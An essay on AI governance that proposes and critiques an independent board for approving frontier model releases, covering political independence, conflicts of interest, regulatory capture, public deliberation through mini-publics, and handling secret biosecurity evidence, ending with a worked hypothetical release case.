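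The six-seat rule gives the best protection against a president who wants a model released, but it helps one who wants a model held back, who could prevent any approval by dismissing four members. Administrations have reasons to do either. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and lifted them within weeks. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported.

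Congress could also draw more attention to a dismissal by requiring the president to explain it in advance. The president must already give 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without that notice. It is also unclear whether *Slaughter* would allow a similar rule for board members.

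The staff need protection as well. A president who left all nine members in place could still weaken the board by dismissing its testers or moving them to other work. The Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may also affect civil servants' job protections.

### Money, access and jobs

Developers can influence a board because it needs things they control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a quick test of whether a supervisor is independent of a company, which is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. The paper proposes paying evaluators from a common fund so that no developer pays the people examining it. It also suggests a 20 percent limit on any contributor's share of the funding for a separate body that would judge companies' public answers about who controls their systems.

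A common fund stops a single developer from punishing the board for an unfavorable report, but a few large companies with similar interests could still threaten to leave together. A compulsory levy would prevent that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it can spend. To be independent of Congress too, an agency needs funding that doesn't require annual approval. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws such funding from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. A year later, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

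Access to models is harder to guarantee, because even an honest developer chooses what to explain. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described this problem at OpenAI at the time. The directors could overrule the chief executive on safety, but they learned about dangers from groups whose members the chief executive controlled. A statutory board that read only the developer's account of the disputed test would have the same weakness. It would need the volunteers' full conversations with the model, its own access to the model, and the right to question engineers without their managers in the room.

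Even full access may not be enough for outside inspectors. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic connected with the Hugging Face breach in May 2026, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Inspectors who didn't know the company's systems could easily have taken longer.

The prospect of a future job can also influence board members. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that U.S. patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia et al., 2015) found that SEC lawyers who went on to private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively than their colleagues. Perhaps law firms want lawyers with a record of winning, while a firm that files patents values an examiner's goodwill. An AI specialist on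 an oversight board has few potential employers, and most of them would remember if the board had refused them approval.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before a supervisor can join a developer. This would weaken the incentive to please a future employer, but two years away from the newest models could also make a specialist's knowledge obsolete. A board could pay former members during that time, which would be better than losing good candidates. The act could also require new members who come from a developer to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer for several years.

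### What counts as evidence of capture

Capture means steering a regulator toward the interests of the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. People have since used the word for almost any decision a company likes. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserve it for cases in which an industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest.

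In that book, Carpenter argues that a convincing charge of capture needs an explicit account of the public interest, which others can dispute. He says it also needs evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused the shift.

A five-to-four vote to release the disputed model would show none of this. Even if one of the five had worked for the developer, the other evidence would be missing. The case would be stronger if a board had announced that it would count borderline plans as successes, dropped the rule after developers lobbied against it, and then approved several models that would have failed under the old rule. Critics could still dispute whether the old rule was good.

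Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation. In weak capture, the industry's influence does harm, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Proof that developers have influenced the board is therefore not enough to justify abolishing it.

Influence can also be unplanned. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, respect their status or move in the same circles. This could easily happen to AI specialists who studied with the developers' staff, but it is hard to prove under Carpenter's test, which requires intent.

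### Financial ties and votes on drugs

Some of the best evidence on financial ties comes from the outside expert committees that advise the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast between 1997 and 2011.

Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members who served on advisory boards only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties would support the company half the time, a member with any exclusive tie would support it about 60 percent of the time, and a member with an exclusive advisory-board tie about 83 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors weren't significantly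 more favorable than members with no ties.

The study doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may choose advisers who already like their products. The FDA also screened members for conflicts and kept some off particular cases, so the data can't show how people with the most serious conflicts would have voted.

On the nine-member board, one member's tie would change the outcome only if the other eight split four to four. If those eight each supported release half the time and judged independently, that would happen about 27 percent of the time. An ordinary exclusive tie would then raise the chance of release by about 3 percentage points, and an advisory-board seat by about 9. The effect would be larger if the member with the tie also persuaded colleagues, as the board's only biologist might.

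The result for members with several ties may not carry over to AI. When the FDA rejects a company's drug, a competitor often gains, so a member's interests in both companies could cancel out. An AI developer may also gain from a competitor's delay, but all developers benefit if the board sets a lenient precedent. A member with shares in several developers would therefore have a reason to favor release in general.

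### Who can say no?

Formal independence and the absence of financial ties are not enough if nobody can use the board's power in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that still makes a difference. They distinguish this from technical control, which is whether a system can be monitored and shut down at all. To exercise control, people need information, authority, independence and time.

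The test is demanding because a board must meet all four conditions. A board with the full file, a legal veto and members nobody can dismiss still fails if the developer releases the model before the members have read the file. An evaluator inside a company may have excellent information and plenty of time but no authority to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this criticism of Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

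For time, they propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two can show whether developers are starting on new models before anyone has dealt with the problems found in the last ones. The proposal's term for this is "review debt". The comparison doesn't show whether a model is safe, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

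They also want evidence that a power works. A satisfactory answer to who can say no must include a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested under observation. If nobody has yet stopped anything, the company should admit it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A new release board could run a drill on an imaginary model to test whether its order would reach the right people at the developer and whether they could carry it out.

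The paper supports its proposals with fifty older practices, from football referees to a cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota assembly line. The authors chose these examples themselves and accept that they are illustrations rather than evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. For now, the authors ask companies only to publish answers, and they think a supervisor with the power to stop a release would need a contract at first and eventually a law. Their four conditions are a sensible checklist for such a law, but the authors don't show how much of each is enough.

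### A board that answers to no one

One objection to an autonomous board is that nine unelected people could make a terrible decision and keep their jobs. This applies to a state board with protected terms, and to a board in any country where members are hard to remove. It no longer applies to a US federal board with a veto, because after *Slaughter* the president can remove its members at any time.

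Autonomy and accountability are compatible because accountability, in Bovens's sense, comes after a decision. Nobody should be able to tell board members how to vote on a pending case, but several kinds of body could question them about the vote afterward, though each would overlook different problems.

An auditor can examine how the board reached its decisions, including those that nobody complained about. The Government Accountability Office would be a natural choice in the United States, because it works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. It could check a sample of the board's files for undisclosed meetings, missing evidence or unexplained changes of method. It would need staff who understood AI tests, and would compete with the board to hire them.

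Courts can overturn a board's unlawful ruling, but developers are likely to sue more often than the public. A developer that can't sell its model has an obvious injury to sue over. A citizen who fears an epidemic usually doesn't, because federal courts require an injury that has already happened or is about to. If refusals are regularly challenged in court and approvals never are, board members will have a reason to approve. Auditing approvals more often than refusals would partly correct this.

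Legislative hearings let elected politicians question board members in public, but they can also be used to influence a case. In 1966 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order because senators had questioned the commission's members too closely about the case while it was pending. A law could require the board to appear before a committee every six months and after each major ruling, while forbidding questions about undecided cases.

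Sunset clauses, or expiry dates, guard against a board that outlives its usefulness. But if the whole act expired, opponents could abolish the board by blocking renewal. Congress could instead let only the board's emergency powers expire after a few years and leave its basic power to review models in place. Legislators would then have to reconsider the powers most open to abuse, and the country would still have a regulator if they failed to agree.

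### Pressure before the vote

Suppose one of the president's advisers calls the chair a week before the nine members vote on the disputed model. The adviser says that a rival country is about to release a similar model and that the president expects the board to approve this one. On the same day, the developer offers the board the volunteers' full conversations with the model, on the condition that the board's only biologist, who once sat on the developer's advisory board, stays on the case.

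The developer's offer is the easier problem, because the act should already entitle the board to the conversations and penalize withholding them, leaving nothing to bargain over. The biologist should withdraw, since an exclusive advisory role had the strongest association with favorable votes in Pham-Kanter's study. But if a release needs six votes from the nine seats, an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against the model, and the board would lose its only expert on the central question. Congress could avoid both problems by having the Senate confirm a few substitute members in advance, including a second biologist.

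No rule can guarantee that the chair won't be dismissed, but the act could require members to record every private contact about a pending case and publish the record before they vote. If the president then dismissed the chair, the public would at least know about the call. The adviser could still present intelligence about the rival country's model, but only in a formal submission that all nine members could read and question.

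## Public deliberation as a check on the board

Public deliberation might give people outside the board a say in the ruling, whereas a published record of private contacts would only show who had tried to influence the nine members. In deliberation, people give one another reasons for and against a decision and may change their minds. Revel and Pénigaud explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) that an ordinary opinion poll collects opinions that nobody has had to justify or examine.

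Public deliberation can supply what the board's expertise can't. If the board has to explain why it counted two flawed plans as failures, a statistician who has never met the members can object. People outside the board may also know something the experts have missed. Moore (2020) recalls in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* that British officials failed to recognize what local farmers knew when assessing how Chernobyl fallout would affect sheep in Cumbria. Biologists have no special authority on how much risk of an epidemic is worth accepting, and deliberation can show what members of the public think about that once they have heard the arguments.

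### Making experts answer for their judgments

Modern governments need experts' reasoning to make sensible policy, but citizens usually can't check it directly. In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, Holst and Molander therefore ask which rules would make experts use their knowledge properly. Some rules apply to experts' conduct. For example, a statute can require board members to rely on scientific methods where these exist and to publish their background material, and can bar anyone with a bad record from reappointment.

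Other rules let people question experts' judgments, starting with specialists in the same field, then other disciplines, officials, affected groups, the legislature and the public. Holst and Molander think it especially important to make experts explain what they don't know, because experts tend to be overconfident and may not notice that a question involves values. In the biological-weapons case, the evaluators would have to admit that planning problems can't show whether a volunteer could carry out the plan in a laboratory.

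People who reason alone tend to look for arguments that support what they already think. A group can correct this, but only if its members think differently from one another. A report by one evaluator is therefore risky, and a report by nine like-minded evaluators may be little better.

Holst and Molander caution that more openness doesn't always help. Publicity can make a discussion worse, experts often explain themselves badly, and there is evidence that laypeople examine an argument less carefully when it comes from an expert. Public testimony can correct a bias, but it can also give weight to a plainly wrong claim. The European Commission's guidelines on expert advice mostly assume that public involvement and good decisions go together, and Holst and Molander think the Commission should address the trade-offs. This is a reason for a release board to seek the public's views mainly on risk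 and fairness, and to have other statisticians check the statistics.

### Representatives, citizens chosen by lot, and campaigners

Moore distinguishes three groups that can question experts. Elected representatives can question them on behalf of voters, who only need to say where a policy hurts them. But representatives are usually laypeople themselves, so they need their own researchers. Citizens chosen by lot can hear the experts and judge their claims. Associations, such as patients' groups and unions, can develop their own expertise, and they don't have to be impartial.

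AIDS activists in the United States changed how researchers ran drug trials. Researchers listened to them partly because they could threaten to withhold the cooperation that the trials needed. People who fear an epidemic have no such leverage over an AI developer, so a statute would have to give them some other power, such as a right to make the board vote again.

These kinds of scrutiny can interfere with one another. Campaigns can protect the public by exposing a weak test, but they can also manufacture doubt about a good one. Experts who expect such attacks may hide their disagreements. Moore cites evidence that economists privately admit to doubts about trade policy that they don't mention in public. Organizers of citizen panels often exclude active campaigners to keep the panels impartial, which also excludes people who know the subject well.

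Moore concludes in *Critical Elitism* that experts' authority depends on real opportunities for protest, opposition and scrutiny. If that is right, a board that shut out its critics to protect its reputation would take away one of the public's best reasons to believe it.

### Six safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a duty to publish reasons and dissents with every ruling. The majority would set out its findings, the standard of risk it applied and its answers to the main objections, and the minority would explain why it disagreed. This gives courts, legislators and critics specific reasoning to challenge, though it doesn't change the ruling. The safeguard fails when lawyers write the same careful paragraphs for every case, or when members vote first and look for reasons afterward. The board could reduce this problem by stating what evidence would have changed its decision. Publishing reasons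 can also distort judgment. Moore notes that experts can't always explain how they know something, and they may choose what looks proper to an audience over what they think will work.

Notice and comment lets the public respond to a proposal before the board votes on it. U.S. agencies already use this procedure for most new rules. They publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones. Commenters have no vote, but a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The procedure suits general rules on testing and acceptable risk, and a shorter version could cover each release. Notice and comment fails if the board has made up its mind before it publishes the proposal.

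In an adversarial hearing, each side can question the other's witnesses before the members vote. A developer will have good lawyers, but often nobody will have the job of arguing against a release, especially if the board's own evaluators support it. The act could fund a public advocate who must present the best case against every release. Witnesses who speak well will still have an advantage, and both sides may ignore the interests of third parties, such as patients waiting for a treatment.

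A standing mini-public, a permanent panel of citizens chosen by lot, could advise on acceptable risk before any particular case arises. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe how much power such a process can have:

- It can inform an authority that remains free to ignore it.
- Its decision can take effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it by a procedure or criteria set in advance.
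- Its decision can be binding.
- A binding process can start automatically when a certain event occurs, so the authority can't avoid it by not asking.
- The process can also control when and how later processes take place.

It is risky to give more power to a deliberative process whose participants are uninformed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. A release board could reasonably be required, at first, to adopt a public panel's recommended limit on risk or publish its reasons for rejecting it. The panel would be much less useful if the board chose the panel's questions, experts and reading material.

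Before an approval took effect, two-thirds of the mini-public or a group of state attorneys general would have the right to suspend it and make the board vote again, but they couldn't substitute their own decision. A competitor might use this right to delay a rival, and a stubborn board could simply approve the same thing again. To limit these problems, the act could allow one request per ruling, require the request to identify new evidence or an unanswered objection, and make the board answer that objection in writing.

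As a last safeguard, the board could ask Congress to decide when a case depends on a choice about values that the act doesn't settle. Congress would have to pass a law to do so, and it might do nothing, in which case the act's interim provisions would apply. Board members might also refer a case just to avoid blame. Deadlines would limit both problems. For example, a committee would have to hold a hearing within 30 days, and the board would have to rule if Congress hadn't acted within 90. Courts could still review whether the board had obeyed the act.

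### Lafont's objection to mini-publics

Supporters of mini-publics claim that deliberation filters out ignorance and prejudice, and that random selection makes the group mirror the population. Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that neither claim justifies giving such a group the power to decide.

If citizens should accept a mini-public's decision because it is likely to be good, then experts might make even better decisions, and adding some foreigners might improve the group further. This justification is no longer a democratic one, and it would even count against ordinary elections, in which people vote without any deliberation.

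Deliberation changes the participants in a mini-public, which weakens the argument that citizens should accept its decision because the participants are like them. Participants study the subject and often reach conclusions that the rest of the public doesn't share, which is the purpose of the exercise. They also disagree among themselves. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. Similarly, citizens have no particular reason to think that the majority of a mini-public, rather than the minority, shares their values.

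On this view, telling people to accept what a random group decides about epidemics is no better than telling them to accept what nine biologists decide. Lafont calls both "blind deference". In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she defines deference as politically blind if people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would make themselves, given their own values and the relevant information. People who know little about a subject can still defer without doing so blindly, as when a voter who knows nothing about tax law follows a party that shares their aims. Freely choosing whom to obey doesn't stop deference from being blind, since people could also freely choose a dictator.

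Lafont would keep mini-publics but objects to treating their results as the end of the debate. If a mini-public reaches a different conclusion from most of the public, a minority can use that result to challenge the majority and reopen the debate.

In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) replies that complete agreement is unattainable and that people can reasonably use others' judgments in many ways without following them blindly. For example, someone might accept majority rule because, under certain conditions, it gives them what they want more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this isn't blind deference, but argues that someone who accepts majority decisions only because they are likely to be correct is still deferring blindly, since a correct decision may conflict with that person's values.

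Bächtiger and Goldberg make a more practical reply in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence* (2020). They doubt that a mini-public can start the wide debate Lafont hopes for, because most people hear little about it beyond its recommendation. They suggest that people could still use the recommendation as a guide, depending on the issue, how strong their own opinion is, whether the recommendation supports it, and how united the group was. If 70 percent of the group backed a cautious recommendation, a person who already leaned toward caution could accept it without reading further, while someone who leaned the other way should look at the arguments and at other sources. If only 52 percent backed it, everyone should look more closely.

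Lafont finds this advice sensible but thinks it leaves out the hardest case, people who have no opinion and simply follow the recommendation. If their votes raised support for a referendum measure from 65 to 80 percent, its opponents would seem much more isolated than they were.

James Fishkin, who developed a method of polling people before and after they deliberate, would try to include far more of the population. According to *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the replies to Lafont's book of that name, he proposes a national holiday on which many mini-publics would discuss the same issue. He admits this would be elaborate and expensive. It might be justified for setting a general limit on AI risk, but hardly for each new model.

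Lafont's objection seems decisive against letting a mini-public veto releases in the name of the people. It is much weaker against a panel that recommends a limit on risk, because the board can reject the recommendation, Congress can overrule both, and campaigners can use the panel's reasons against any of them. The objection also applies to the board if it sets the limit alone. Citizens have no reason to expect nine specialists to share their values, so the board would be asking them for the same blind deference.

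### Britain's consultation on mitochondrial donation

Britain's handling of mitochondrial donation shows how a regulator, the public and a legislature can divide responsibility for such a decision. Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which mothers pass on to their children. Mitochondrial donation replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria with healthy ones from another woman's egg. The child therefore has DNA from three people, and daughters can pass on the donor's mitochondrial DNA.

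In 2012 the government asked the HFEA, the fertility regulator whose rules keep doctors and researchers in a minority, to find out what the public thought. The HFEA held workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, where the same participants met twice, and commissioned 979 face-to-face interviews with a sample of the public. It also held open meetings and a discussion with affected patients, and published a questionnaire that anyone could answer. A separate panel of scientists assessed whether the techniques were safe.

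In March 2013 the HFEA reported broad support. But most of the roughly 1,800 people who answered the open questionnaire were opposed, and critics accused the regulator of playing this down. When the government consulted on draft regulations in 2014, about 1,150 of some 1,850 responses opposed them. People who volunteered an opinion were more hostile than those the researchers selected, perhaps because people with strong objections are more likely to write in. A regulator that decides how much weight to give each method therefore has considerable influence over the result.

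Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the House of Commons and 280 to 48 in the House of Lords. The HFEA licensed the first clinic in 2017, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children.

This process is a good model for a release board in one respect, its division of roles. Scientists assessed safety, the public discussed whether the technique was acceptable, and elected politicians made the final choice. But a single case can't show that the consultation made the law better or more widely accepted. The process also took three years, during which the question hardly changed. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

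### Whether mini-publics make decisions seem more legitimate

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested how people react to a mini-public they didn't take part in. The study gave 1,309 people in Ireland descriptions of imaginary political decisions. The descriptions varied in whether a mini-public had discussed the issue, whether the final decision followed its recommendation, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision. The outcome always went against the respondent's own preference, because people who get what they want tend to think the process was fair anyway.

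Respondents thought the process was fairer and were more willing to accept the decision when a mini-public had taken part, but mostly only if the final decision followed its recommendation. When the recommendation was overruled, it made no difference whether parliament or the voters had done so. Most of the gain came from people with little trust in politics.

Governments often don't follow the recommendations that come out of public deliberation. In 2019 France asked 150 citizens, chosen by lot, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without a filter" (Ter-Minassian, *Democratizing AI Governance*, 2025). The citizens made 149 proposals. Germann and colleagues report that the government rejected 53 percent of the recommendations and watered down or otherwise changed another 37 percent.

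A board that convened citizens and then ignored them would probably gain little public acceptance. But if it always followed them to gain acceptance, they would in effect be making the decision, and Lafont's objection would fully apply. Promising citizens only a written answer leaves the decision with the board, although the experiment didn't test how people react to a well-explained refusal. It also measured only perceived legitimacy, and only in response to imaginary decisions.

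In a survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien that Lafont discusses, people wanted a mini-public to include enough members who resembled them on the trait most relevant to the issue, as well as members from the opposing side. This suggests that a panel on risks from AI should include both people who hope for new treatments and people who think no added risk is acceptable, and that organizers should check for those views, as well as for age and region, when they select members.

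### Citizens' deliberations on AI

AI companies have organized some large public deliberations. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a forum on bullying in virtual reality that Meta ran in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 participants, about generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users about themselves.

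In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose principles for a model. In some areas, a model trained on those principles gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore, who designs citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on a similar program, wants companies to do much more to involve the public.

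Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, are skeptical of forums that companies control. The company usually chooses the questions, may leave out those that threaten its business, and decides afterward which answers are practical. They argue that the public also needs ways to challenge decisions from outside. This requires that people can organize, that a separate body can check the company, and that independent sources of information exist.

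These exercises show that companies can recruit thousands of people and get usable answers from them. None covered the question the board faces, which is whether a company should release a model after a disputed test of dangerous capabilities, so there is little evidence on how well citizens would handle it.

### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Secrecy is the hardest problem for public deliberation about biological weapons, partly because experts disagree about what is safe to publish. In December 2011, a U.S. biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals publish the main conclusions, but not the methods, of two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Three months later, after the researchers had revised their papers, the board supported publishing both in full, one unanimously and the other by twelve votes to six.

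The release board should therefore not make the final decision about what it withholds. It could publish a list of withheld items with a general reason for each, and let an independent reviewer with a security clearance order more disclosure. The public advocate would need a clearance too. Britain has a similar role in some national security cases, where a lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person the court has excluded. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. The arrangement is imperfect because the excluded person can't suggest a reply to evidence they haven't seen.

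The mini-public can avoid most of this difficulty if it considers how much risk is acceptable in general. Citizens don't need to know how to grow a virus to discuss whether a 1 percent chance of mass harm is too high.

### Decisions that can't wait

The French citizens met for seven sessions over several months and still lacked time to properly consider over 1,000 public contributions. Ter-Minassian notes that high-stakes decisions about AI may need an immediate response from experts. Landemore proposes starting fast and becoming more thorough later. AI systems would consult huge numbers of people and draft a statement within months. People would then debate it online, and citizens' assemblies would eventually revise or replace it.

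AI could help a board read thousands of comments quickly. But Revel and Pénigaud warn against treating an AI-written summary of public opinion as binding, because the result depends on how the system is designed. They compare such summaries to a compass, which helps people find a direction without prescribing a route. It would also be a conflict of interest for a developer's model to summarize the public's objections to its own successor.

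A release board does better to deliberate before a decision becomes urgent. If citizens, the board and Congress have already discussed how much risk is acceptable, board members only have to apply that limit when a case arrives.

### Organized lobbying

People have more reason to manipulate a consultation when its outcome matters more. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and a college student who supported the rules submitted over 7 million more.

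A board can make mass comment campaigns pointless by responding to arguments instead of counting comments. A million copies of one letter would then have the same effect as a single copy. The board could also require commenters to disclose who, if anyone, paid them.

Small groups are easier to influence than a whole country. Activists lobbied the French citizens near their meeting place, and some participants thought the experts were steering them. A mini-public could keep its members' names private until it reported, and let both critics and supporters of a release choose some of the experts. If the names were private, journalists couldn't check whether a member had a financial interest, so an independent official would have to.

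### From the filing to the challenge

The table gives one possible timetable for an ordinary release decision and another for an emergency order to stop a model already in use.

| Step | Ordinary decision | Emergency order | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing or alarm | Day 0 | Hour 0 | That it happened, and a summary without laboratory details |
| Notice | Day 7 | Within 24 hours of the order | The question, the total scores, and a list of what the board is withholding |
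| Written comments | Days 7–37 | Days 4–9 | All comments, after a check for dangerous details |
| Larger test | Days 14–60 | None before the order | The design in outline and the total scores, but not the problems or answers |
| Hearing | Day 75 | Day 10 | An open session on benefits, safeguards and acceptable risk, but not the closed session on laboratory steps |
| Vote | Day 90, by all nine members | Within 72 hours by three members, then by day 14 by all nine | Votes, reasons and dissents, but not a secret annex |
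| Effect | Approval on day 111, refusal at once | At once | The order and any conditions |
| Reconsideration | Request by day 111, new vote within 30 days | The full board's vote by day 14 | The objection and the board's answer, without dangerous details |
| Later review | Regular congressional hearing | Congressional committee and mini-public within 90 days | An open hearing and a report |

An emergency order would expire on day 14 unless the full board renewed it. The fast procedure should be used only to stop a model. Otherwise a president who wanted to beat a rival country could call the race an emergency and get a model approved in three days, before anyone had read the file.

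Suppose Congress let the board set the limit on risk. A year before the developer filed, a standing mini-public of 100 residents recommended, by 71 votes to 29, that the board refuse any release with more than a 1 percent chance of causing mass harm. The board adopted this limit after a public comment period and published its answers to the main objections.

The developer files its application, and a week later the board publishes the total scores from the disputed test. A substitute biologist replaces the member who once sat on the developer's advisory board. The public record also shows that one of the president's advisers has called the chair. In the written comments, patients' groups describe the research that a delay would hold up, and a hospital association asks how the developer would check who was using the model.

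The evaluators publish their scoring rules in outline and repeat the test with 110 volunteers in each group. This time 36 succeed with the model and 20 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time, so the model probably helps. But the improvement could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 percentage points, and somebody still has to judge how better plans would affect the chance of an epidemic. At the open hearing, the public advocate makes the chief evaluator explain that the test doesn't measure this. In the closed session, the advocate questions the evaluators about the laboratory steps.

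All nine members conclude that an unrestricted release would exceed the 1 percent limit. Five of them vote to let vetted laboratories use the model, because they think this would bring the chance below the limit. The other four dissent because this estimate depends on the developer's checks on its customers, which only the developer has tested.

The hospital association takes the dissenters' argument to the mini-public, and 70 of its 100 members vote to force reconsideration. They haven't seen the secret annex and don't need to, because the objection concerns a claim that nobody outside the company has tested. Their vote suspends the approval for up to 30 days while the board hires outside testers to try to get past the checks. Within a week, the testers get access to the model by posing as a fictitious laboratory.

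One member of the majority changes sides, and the board now votes five to four against the release. Its new ruling explains in general terms how the checks failed, but leaves out details that would help someone repeat the trick. The developer can improve its checks and file again, or ask a court whether the board exceeded its powers. The patients' groups can ask Congress to set a higher limit.
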